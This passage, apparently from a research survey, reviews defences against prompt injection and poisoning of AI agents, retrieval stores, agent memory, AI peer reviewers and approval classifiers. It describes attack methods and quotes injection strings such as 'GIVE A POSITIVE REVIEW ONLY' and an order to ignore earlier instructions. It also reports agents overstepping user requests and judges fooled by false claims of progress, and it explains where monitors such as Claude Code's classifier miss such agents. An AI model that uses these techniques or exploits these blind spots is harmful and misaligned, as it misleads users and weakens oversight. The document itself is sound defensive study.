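PACE decides just before a tool runs, when the actual arguments are known. Its path check uses a graph of where values came from. If untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect through the pending call, PACE looks for the lowest-weight set of links to cut. It can't change past calls, so it usually has to block the pending one.

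The effect check compares the proposed call's effects with a permission compiled from the user's authenticated request. The permission can limit the call's purpose, resource, arguments, budget and time. Text that the model reads or writes can't create or widen the permission, so PACE avoids the weakness in Progent's update step.

Li and colleagues describe a strict version, in which a call must pass both checks, and a looser one, in which the effect check can restore a call that the path check blocked. Their strongest guarantees cover the strict version, but all the experiments used the looser one. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes as having longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties, the path check proposed blocking 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%). The agent could finish its tasks only because the effect check overruled many of those blocks.

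In the tested version, a decision about what the agent is authorized to do can override a decision about where its data came from. For example, if Ana's request compiled into permission to pay any bill of up to 500 euros, the path check would block the payment to the forger, but the effect check could then allow it.

Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, PACE cut the success rate of the most successful type of attack from 48% to 0% with Qwen-3.8-27B, from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 100% to 8.1% with gpt-5.6-luna. Task completion fell by less than three points. The worst result came from InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where 30.8% of enhanced attacks still succeeded against gpt-5.6-luna, down from 50.5%.

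The ranking against other defences is less reliable than the comparison with an undefended agent. Li and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves and found a 36% attack success rate for CaMeL with gpt-5.6-luna on AgentDojo, although CaMeL's developers had reported no successful injections within their threat model. Differences in models, attacks or implementation could explain the gap.

### Which check did the work

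Li and colleagues ran the same 1,167 cases with every combination of the path check, the effect check and a third component that reduces needless refusals, to separate the effects of each. They used only the Qwen model. The table gives attack success first, then completed user tasks. PASB is a benchmark for personal assistants.

| Components switched on | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | PASB |
|---|---|---|---|
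| None | 37.4% / 76.8% | 25.0% / 66.7% | 41.4% / 100% |
| Path check | 0.0% / 13.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 0.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0% / 64.6% | 1.7% / 36.7% | 0.0% / 100% |
| Path and effect checks | 0.0% / 65.2% | 1.7% / 36.7% | 0.0% / 100% |
| All three | 0.0% / 67.2% | 0.0% / 33.3% | 0.0% / 100% |

On its own, the path check stopped attacks largely by keeping the agent from doing its work. The effect check stopped nearly as many attacks, or more, and left the agent usable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit over smaller ones, since several of those did equally well.

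The experiment can't show that provenance is unnecessary once permissions are precise enough, because when the effect check stops an attack, the path check has nothing left to stop. To measure the value of provenance, the researchers would need many attacks that use only calls the user's request allows.

The table also shows that the complete system halved the number of finished tasks on these 60 AgentDyn cases, though the loss on the full benchmark was under three points. The third component matters most on MCPTox, which plants attacks in tool descriptions. The path and effect checks together led to refusals in 98.5% of cases on that benchmark, and adding the third component reduced that to 2.3%.

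### How far rules on arguments can replace provenance

A rule on an argument can serve the same purpose as provenance when a trusted person supplied the right value in advance, as with Ana's saved payees. It is much weaker when the value first appears in untrusted text, because a pattern that accepts any well-formed account number also accepts the forger's. Progent's narrowing step could make things worse. Suppose the first rules let Ana's assistant pay any account up to 500 euros. After the assistant reads the forged invoice, the model might restrict payments to the account number printed there. The solver would accept the new rules automatically because they allow fewer calls than the old ones. The forger would gain no new permission, since the old rules already allowed payments to his account, but the assistant could no longer pay the plumber.

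Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks arguments without recording what data they came from, so it only approximates a rule such as Biba's. They suggest a monitor that also tracks provenance, but note that software that monitors only a tool's inputs and outputs can't detect how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. PACE has the same limit. Its path guarantee covers values that the software can match to a recorded source, but not text that the model has rewritten.

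### Attacks that stay within granted authority

PACE's adaptive test excludes the hardest cases, in which the attack needs only actions within the agent's authority. Li and colleagues found that 375 of the 629 AgentDojo pairings required the agent to exceed its authority, and they drew 30 of those for the test. An automated search then made up to 50 attempts per pairing, rewriting the planted text each time. It succeeded in 21 of the 30 pairings against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate against PACE extends up to 11.4%.

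The search could change only the wording of the attack. PACE's effect check compares the proposed call with the user's request, and planted wording changes neither the request nor the limits compiled from it. The agent proposed the attacker's call 157 times, and PACE blocked every one. The test confirms that persuading the model doesn't defeat the permission check, which is useful to know but close to what the design implies.

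It is little evidence about the other 254 pairings, in which the attacker's calls passed the authority check. PACE applies eight further conditions, which may stop some of them, but the search didn't test this. The researchers left the banking suite, the one closest to Ana's forged invoice, out of the adaptive test. In that suite, 84 of the 144 pairings passed the authority check.

The Progent and FIDES papers also set aside attacks that need no extra authority. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, and they excluded two travel attacks that steer the agent to a different hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel's information could falsify it, and that a person couldn't detect this either. The argument is reasonable, but falsified information is a real danger for an agent that books hotels. The false package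 descriptions in the experiments by Louck and colleagues worked the same way.

AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected the apparent successes in their experiments and decided that none of those against systems with checks was a real injection. This was partly because some actions were permitted, such as adding a calendar event with no participants, and some attacks changed only the agent's reply. The low attack success rates for these systems therefore mainly cover attempts to make the agent do something it isn't permitted to do.

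Narisetty and colleagues say their next experiment will be an attack confined to authorised actions. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested a similar attack, though not against these monitors. They studied coding agents that work with software run by other teams. A backend service is authorised to report its own errors, and a coding agent needs those reports to fix problems. The service has no authority over files on the developer's computer, but the agent has tools for changing them. In the attack, a compromised service returns an error message that presents a harmful action as part of the repair.

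Across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages, 2,845 of 3,000 attempts (94.8%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against the commercial agent Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Some attacks drained resources instead of stealing data, by leading agents to repeat their debugging until the agents used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the harmless task.

The attack's success depended heavily on where the text appeared. Fu and colleagues gave agents the same words in an old debugging file, in a runtime log, and in the error message that followed the agent's own action. The attack succeeded 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3% of the time, respectively, with GPT-5.4-mini, and 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents gave the most weight to the error message, the source they had the best reason to consult.

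General warnings in the prompt did little to stop attacks. Explicit bans on certain operations stopped many but also led agents to refuse legitimate work, because developers sometimes need to change a file's permissions. Fu and colleagues suggest tying each message to the part of the system that its sender controls and checking sensitive actions when the agent attempts them. The agent could then use a backend's error message to explain a failure in the backend, but not to justify changing the developer's files. They leave building and testing such a system to later work.

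## Experiments on poisoned documents and memory

Attacks that stay within an agent's permissions often work by getting it to believe something false. This is easiest to study in a system with hardly any permissions, such as a program that only answers questions. The program can't pay a bill or delete a file, so there is almost no access to restrict. But a stranger who gets a false passage into its documents can still change its answers, and the person who asked may act on them.

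Many such programs use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering a question with passages fetched from a document store. It works in four steps:

1. In advance, software cuts the documents into short passages. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
2. When a user asks a question, the retriever computes an embedding for the question and compares it with the embedding of each passage.
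3. The retriever selects the *k* most similar passages, often five or ten.
4. The software puts those passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

The similarity score measures how closely a passage matches the question. It doesn't measure whether the passage is true.

### Five planted passages among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions for a planted passage to succeed. The retriever has to select it, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. They built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. For the first part, an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can copy the expected question, because the retriever selects text that resembles the question. The second part is a false story of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote to support the attacker's answer. For the question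 "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the story was that Tim Cook had left Apple to take the job.

The researchers attacked 100 questions from each of three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They planted five passages for each question, the same number that the retriever fetched. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO.

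Those rates are less surprising than they look, because usually all five passages the model read were planted. A more informative follow-up experiment fixed the number of planted passages among the five.

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

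When the system was given one planted passage and four genuine ones, it followed the planted one about half the time. Some of the genuine passages probably didn't contain the answer, since the system got only 70% to 83% of the questions right without an attack. Even so, having mostly genuine passages clearly protected it poorly.

The false stories contain no instructions. Zou and colleagues compared them with planted instructions to output a particular answer whenever someone asked a given question. On HotpotQA, where the retriever found both kinds of text almost every time, the instructions succeeded 93% of the time and the stories 99%. A model that ignored every instruction in its data would still have been vulnerable to the false stories, which were the more effective attack.

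Simple countermeasures did little. Fetching 50 passages instead of five reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA only to 41%, even though at most a tenth of the passages were planted. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently.

### Later attacks and filters

Attackers now need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one per question. According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), the CorruptRAG passage describes the true answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. ToxicRAG's own attack also uses a single passage, which explains how the facts supposedly changed and cites several authorities that appear independent. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads the attack over two passages so that neither draws an unusual share of the model's attention. It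 reports high success rates when the other eight passages are genuine.

Many defences filter out suspicious passages before the model answers. PoisonedRAG's passages all contain the question, so their embeddings are similar and a filter can detect them fairly easily by looking for unusually tight clusters. *CamoDocs* (2026) avoids this by leaving the question out and scattering the embeddings. It reports successful attacks across seven defences and five models.

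*RAGSentinel* (2026) filters out passages that disagree with the rest. It adds each passage to the question separately and measures how the passage shifts an encoder's internal state. Genuine passages tend to shift it in a common direction, so the filter removes the outliers. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports some of the lowest attack success rates. Against the PoisonedRAG attack, they averaged 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS-MARCO, and the filter discarded at most 10% of genuine passages. These are good results against a known attack, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues on prompt-injection defences suggest that an attacker who has studied the filter could succeed more often.

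RAGSentinel assumes that most of the retrieved passages are genuine. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) states that no defence can guarantee a correct answer when most passages are planted, unless it has an outside source of truth. Suppose three passages support one answer and two support another. A filter that only compares the passages gets the same input whether the three are genuine or planted, so it has to treat both cases alike.

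### Whether models use what they know about sources

Outside information about the sources might break such a tie. A passage could carry its publisher's name, a date or a reliability score, but these help only if the model uses them.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. Neither table was more plausible than the other, and the models couldn't have learned the answer in training. They first measured how likely each model was to choose each answer, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how those likelihoods changed. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

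However, repetition could reverse the order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, under the same username, every model preferred it to the government's table. The second copy added no evidence, but it shifted the preference by an average of 30 points. Naming two different users above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, which an attacker can produce with almost no effort.

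Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested separately whether models can identify the more reliable source and whether they act on it. In each scenario, two observers disagree, and one has a better record of past reports. The researchers then swap the two records and leave everything else unchanged. They measure

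Δ = Pr(B | second observer has the better record) − Pr(B | first observer has the better record)

where B is the answer that the second observer supports. A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. Similar comparisons measure the effect of when an event happened and of whether two reports rest on separate evidence.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of event time (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
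|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.4 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the more reliable observer but then ignored that in its decision. Asking a model which source it trusts is therefore a poor way to predict how it will use the sources. The low scores can be improved, since adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to an organised list of the reports raised the effect of the records by 39 and 47 points in two of the Qwen models.

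GPT-6 Sol's results are encouraging if the records and dates are correct, and in these tests the researchers supplied both. In a real document store, a date may come from the passage itself, and CorruptRAG works by claiming that the true answer is out of date. A model that heavily weights recent events might be easier to fool this way, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

Apparent expertise can also mislead a model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models on a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. One source described a sound method but reported impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. All six models usually recognised that error when they reviewed the claim alone. In the discussion, however, the impossible figures increased the source's influence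 about 74% as much as valid ones did.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that one source's interval was suspiciously narrow, but still moved its estimate most of the way towards that source. The suspicious source claimed 49%, the other sources averaged about 82%, and the model's final estimate was 52% to 55%.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They conclude that such prompts make models more sceptical of everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.4 was more selective. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate completely, its reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.04. A designer would still have to know the errors in advance to write the checklist.

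Asking a model to judge how trustworthy its documents are in general may help even less. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated its documents before rewriting its answers, and its score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Permission to read a document

Companies already know who may open each file. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed that this does little to protect against false content. They studied Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from company files, in an invented fleece jacket company. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report showing that sales are rising. Eve, who works under her, writes a false report that sales are falling and shares it with Bob, the sales director.

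The attack failed at first. When Bob asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, and he could see that they conflicted. Eve then wrote in her document that it "trumps all other documents" and that nobody should cite any other, and Copilot gave Bob only her figures. She also wrote that Copilot should not cite the document, for privacy reasons, which removed the link that would have led Bob to her.

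Eve is allowed to create and share files, and Bob is allowed to read what she shares. These permissions correctly determine whether Bob may read Eve's report, but not whether the report is credible enough to support an answer about company sales.

Eve's added line is partly an order, so a model trained to ignore orders in data might have gone back to showing both reports. That would have been an improvement, because Bob would have known to check. But CorruptRAG shows that an attacker can discredit the true document with a false claim and no order.

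Reducing what Eve could read delayed the attack but didn't stop it. With 500 genuine files on the subject and five false ones, the attack took effect after 336 seconds when Eve could read all the genuine files and 587 seconds when she could read half. The paper reports delays and example answers, not success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the attack worked on the 2024 product.

The false figures can also lose their connection to Eve. If Bob puts Copilot's answer in a new report, her numbers appear under his name, and she can delete the original file. In the tests, Copilot stopped using a deleted false file after about 42 seconds, but Bob's report would remain. A provenance record that listed only each file's author would then make the claim look more credible than when Eve first wrote it.

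Read permissions are still necessary for keeping secrets, though they too can fail. Copilot kept revealing the contents of a confidential file for nearly three minutes after the file was deleted, and EchoLeak, a later attack on the same product, could extract private data through an email.

### A vote among five passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that doesn't require the model to judge sources. In its simplest form, the software asks the model to answer from each passage separately and then takes a vote, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

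One question in the PoisonedRAG experiments is who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*. The true answer is Lalo Schifrin, and the attacker wants the system to answer John Williams. The retriever fetches five passages. If two are planted and the other three give the true answer, Schifrin has a three-to-two majority, but replacing one more true passage with a planted one gives Williams the majority.

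The general condition is

v₁ − v₂ > k′

where

- v₁ is the number of genuine passages that support the leading answer,
- v₂ is the number of genuine passages that support the runner-up,
- k′ is the number of planted passages.

If the leading answer's margin over the runner-up in genuine votes is greater than k′, the number of planted passages, it wins whatever those passages contain, because they can add at most k′ votes to a rival. With three genuine votes for the leading answer, none for a rival, and two planted passages, the condition holds because 3 − 0 is greater than 2. With two genuine votes and three planted passages, it fails because 2 − 0 is less than 3.

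The guarantee holds only if the retriever fetches no more than two planted passages, all three genuine passages contain the answer, and the model reads each one correctly. The software must also recognise "Schifrin" and "Lalo Schifrin" as the same answer. For longer answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each response, counts how many responses contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones.

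The retriever often returns passages that don't answer the question, and the answers drawn from them count as abstentions. The table shows the results when the answer with the most votes wins.

| Passages with the true answer | Planted passages | Passages with no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | True answer wins, 3–2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | False answer wins, 3–2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Tie |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | True answer wins, 1–0 |
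| 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | False answer wins, 2–1 |

When passages vote on the answer and only one has the true answer, one planted passage is enough to block it and two to replace it. Requiring at least three votes would stop two planted passages from winning, but the system would then fail to answer such questions even without an attacker. Voting is therefore least able to protect rare facts, which people have most reason to look up.

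Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them planted. Using a small model, Mistral-7B, it guaranteed a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. When the model had to write a short answer, the keyword method guaranteed only 38%, although it answered 71% correctly without an attack. The guarantee holds against any text the attacker could plant. It doesn't cover the other questions, but the attacks the researchers tried succeeded at most 15% of the time. With five planted passages out of ten, RobustRAG could no longer guarantee correct answers.

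RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also doesn't suit questions whose answer combines facts from several passages, because no single passage can answer them.

Voting across passages is still much better than letting a model read them all together. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, attacks that planted two of the five passages succeeded 64% to 76% of the time. A vote would have stopped these attacks whenever the other three passages gave the right answer.

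*Cordon-MAS* (2026) converts each passage into structured claims before any agent can act on it. This removes the free text in which an attacker could hide instructions. But the structured claims can still be false, so the system also needs a way to decide between conflicting ones.

### Who may write to the store

Voting works only if something else limits how many passages an attacker can plant, because a vote counts passages and one person can write many. The underlying weakness, described in *RAGuard* (2026), is that the model treats retrieved passages as evidence, so anyone who can write to the store can steer its answers. Limiting who may write to the store is a form of capability scoping, and here it protects what the system believes.

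Suppose only Alice and her fellow managers can add files to a folder of sales reports, and Copilot answers sales questions from that folder alone. Copilot would never use Eve's report to answer Bob, however persuasive it was. As with Ana's list of saved payees, someone has decided in advance whom to trust. This restriction wouldn't protect against Alice's own mistakes or a thief using her account, and Eve's figures would still get into the folder if a manager copied them into a new report.

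A company that wants everyone to contribute could instead give each verified author one vote. Three false reports from Eve would then count as one. The software would need a reliable record of authorship and a way to prevent people from opening several accounts, so this design combines write permissions with provenance.

Neither approach works well on the open web, where anyone can publish. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Xiang and colleagues expect a trusted search engine to keep most planted pages out of the top results. That expectation is reasonable for popular subjects but less so for a question that only a few pages discuss. They also choose not to rely on a page's rank or date, since attackers can manipulate both.

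### False entries in an agent's memory

The notes that an agent saves between sessions are also a store, which the agent writes itself. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memory, describes retrieval from it with a simple equation. Before session *t*, the agent retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where

- Mₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it,
- xₜ is the user's new request,
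- ρ is the method that selects which entries to retrieve.

If a tool returns an attacker's text in one session, the agent may save part of it to memory. Any later request that resembles the saved text can then retrieve it, even if the attacker is absent and the original message no longer exists.

In Ana's Case C, an assistant with memory might read the false news of payment and save the note "plumber's boiler invoice paid". Even if Ana deleted the forged email the same day, the note would remain. When the real plumber sent a reminder a month later, the assistant might rely on the note, which looks like its own record, and tell Ana that she had already paid.

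*Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrated this kind of delayed attack, which it calls sleeper memory poisoning. A document or other outside content leads the assistant to save an invented fact about the user, which the assistant can then retrieve and use in a later conversation. Some attack texts worked across several systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The protection from warnings in the prompt varied with the model and with whether the attacker had adapted to the warnings.

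The study got more promising results with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They distinguished attacks from ordinary text with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adapting a probe from one model to another lowered the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85. A company that runs its own model could use a probe to check text before saving it, but customers who use a model only through a web service usually can't see the internal activity it reads.

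Some reported memory attacks are impractical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that letting agents save and retrieve entries freely helps them with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. This is to be expected if those defences look for instructions, because a planted statement such as "invoice paid" doesn't contain any.

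Write permissions can also help here. The strictest rule would let the assistant save only what Ana types herself. This would keep out the forger's note, but also the new phone number in a genuine email from the plumber. A looser rule would let the assistant save outside claims with their source, marked as unconfirmed until it finds better evidence. The note about the boiler would then stay unconfirmed until the payment appeared in the bank's records.

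## Experiments on models that judge, approve or work beside other agents

An overseer is a person or model that judges, approves or flags another agent's work. It may have no tools. A model that marks exam essays only returns a number, so it has no permissions to restrict, but a school will act on that number. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested essays that contained instructions to the grader. With a simple grading prompt and no protection, the model gave these essays an average of 6.43 extra points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

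Ana could have a second model approve her assistant's payments. That model would have no access to her bank, but any payment it approved would go through. Restricting its access limits what it can do directly, but doesn't make its decisions reliable.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions for AI tools to give good reviews. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes one case in which the words "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW ONLY" were in white text on a white page. A person wouldn't see them, but software that extracts text from the file would pick them up.

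Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, sorted the prompts from 18 manuscripts into four types, ranging from a one-line demand to a full outline of the desired review. One defence of hiding such prompts is that they catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because the prompts consistently favoured the papers' authors. A prompt meant as a trap would only need to make an AI-written review recognisable.

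In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took one prompt of each type from real manuscripts and hid it in 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. AI models then rated each paper three times on a scale of 1 to 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
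| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions and be positive | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Statement that a language model should recommend acceptance | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 |
| Both of these | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 |
| Detailed guidelines for a favourable review | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 |

The crude order had almost no effect on GPT-5. Putting it before the statement about acceptance removed most of that statement's effect, probably because GPT-5 had been trained to resist the phrase. The detailed guidelines, which don't tell the model to ignore anything, raised its ratings by 1.24 points.

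Another model then rewrote the prompts for up to three rounds, using the reviews as feedback. This brought the Gemini and DeepSeek averages to between 9.75 and 10, and GPT-5's to at most 6.99. The researchers counted each paper's highest rating from any round, so some of the gain is luck, but luck can't explain how close the Gemini and DeepSeek averages are to the maximum.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers. They used a doctored font that shows people a copyright notice while software reads an order to give only a positive review. The order raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores to 8 or above for 63% to 69% of the papers it had scored below 8, depending on the conference. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the share never exceeded 8%.

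These low figures may not hold for subtler wording, since the order tested was a crude kind that GPT-5 also resisted. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tried disguised instructions, including some encoded in Base64. Of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most easily swayed, with an attack success rate of 80%. The paper suggests that stronger models are often easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better.

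Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple injections produced acceptance rates of up to 100%. But many models accepted over 95% of papers even without an injection. An attacker has little to gain by targeting these models, and an editor would learn almost nothing from their reviews, with or without an attack.

As a defence, Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek to look for injections before scoring. It found 99 out of 100, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 for clean papers. But many individual scores were still wrong, with 25 papers more than 1.5 points too high and 17 too low by the same margin. The researchers then had a separate model do the search, and software deleted any injection it found before the reviewer read the paper. This left three papers too high and none too low. When attackers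 wrote prompts designed to escape detection, however, the first defence found only 24 out of 100.

### Hidden instructions from the organisers

Conference organisers have since used the same weakness to enforce their own rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML hid an instruction in every submitted PDF. It told any AI reading the file to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers.

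The 80% figure shows that models act on hidden text without establishing who wrote it. It doesn't measure how often a hidden prompt could secure a good review, because a harmless request for two phrases is easier to obey than an order to praise a bad paper. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML's organisers called authors' hidden prompts an attempt to subvert peer review, but said that prompts for detecting AI use were acceptable. Both kinds of prompt arrive in the same file, but they differ in who wrote them and what that person is entitled to ask of a reviewer.

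People can also be wrong about who wrote a hidden prompt. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid similar prompts in papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the prompt. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online.

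### Persuasion without instructions

A model that ignored every hidden instruction in a paper could still misjudge the paper. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent revised papers without changing their experiments, figures, equations or results. It could rewrite the abstract, related work and discussion, and it used AI reviews of each version to choose the next edits, for at most eight rounds. Across three reviewer models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

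Clearer writing deserves some reward, but Yang and colleagues found that polishing sentences helped much less than changing how a reviewer interpreted the work. Reviewers sometimes treated a limitation as solved because the paper now discussed it. In the main tests, the agent used the same model as the reviewer and could consult the reviewer repeatedly, which most authors couldn't do. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a more extreme experiment, BadScientist, in which AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers that reported no real experiments.

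Agents can mislead a model that grades their work in the same way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 records of agents working on websites. The researchers kept every action and screenshot and rewrote only the agents' reasoning. In one record, the user wanted a trip starting on March 30 and the agent clicked March 31, so the judge marked the task as failed. After the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected March 30, the judge marked the task as a success, although the record still showed the wrong click.

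False claims of progress in the agent's reasoning raised the rate at which GPT-4o passed failed tasks by about 27 percentage points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning reduced the rise to 18 points. Removing the reasoning eliminated the false claims, but it also lowered the rate at which judges recognised genuine successes by up to 13 points, probably because they could no longer tell what some of the actions were for. The researchers arranged the false claims, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents make them unprompted.

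### What an overseer gets to read

Designers of commercial agents face the same trade-off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they could contain a stranger's instructions.

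As a result, the classifier loses some information about where the details in an agent's actions came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this, partly because including the removed text made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. When given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

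In Anthropic's tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' real work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's history.

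Ana's Case B raises the same question of consent. Her request to "clear out my old mail" resembles one in Anthropic's incident log, where an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete shared copies of code. Anthropic designed the classifier to block such deletions because the request is vague and they can't be undone. A similar check could have prevented the loss of Ana's letters.

The forged invoice is harder to catch. The classifier would receive Ana's order to pay her bills and a call that pays 240 euros to an account, and the two would appear to match. Showing the classifier the invoice wouldn't help, because the invoice has the forger's account number on it. It would need information from a more reliable source, such as Ana's list of saved payees.

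Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more facts of this kind about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Software can look up whether a repository is public without relying on the agent's account or a stranger's text, so developers can give the classifier more context without adding untrusted text.

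A classifier can also mistake an agent's order for a user's. When the main agent gives a task to a helper, the helper receives the instructions as user messages, so a classifier that monitored only the helper would treat every task as authorised. Anthropic runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while it can still compare the task with the user's request, and again when the helper returns its results.

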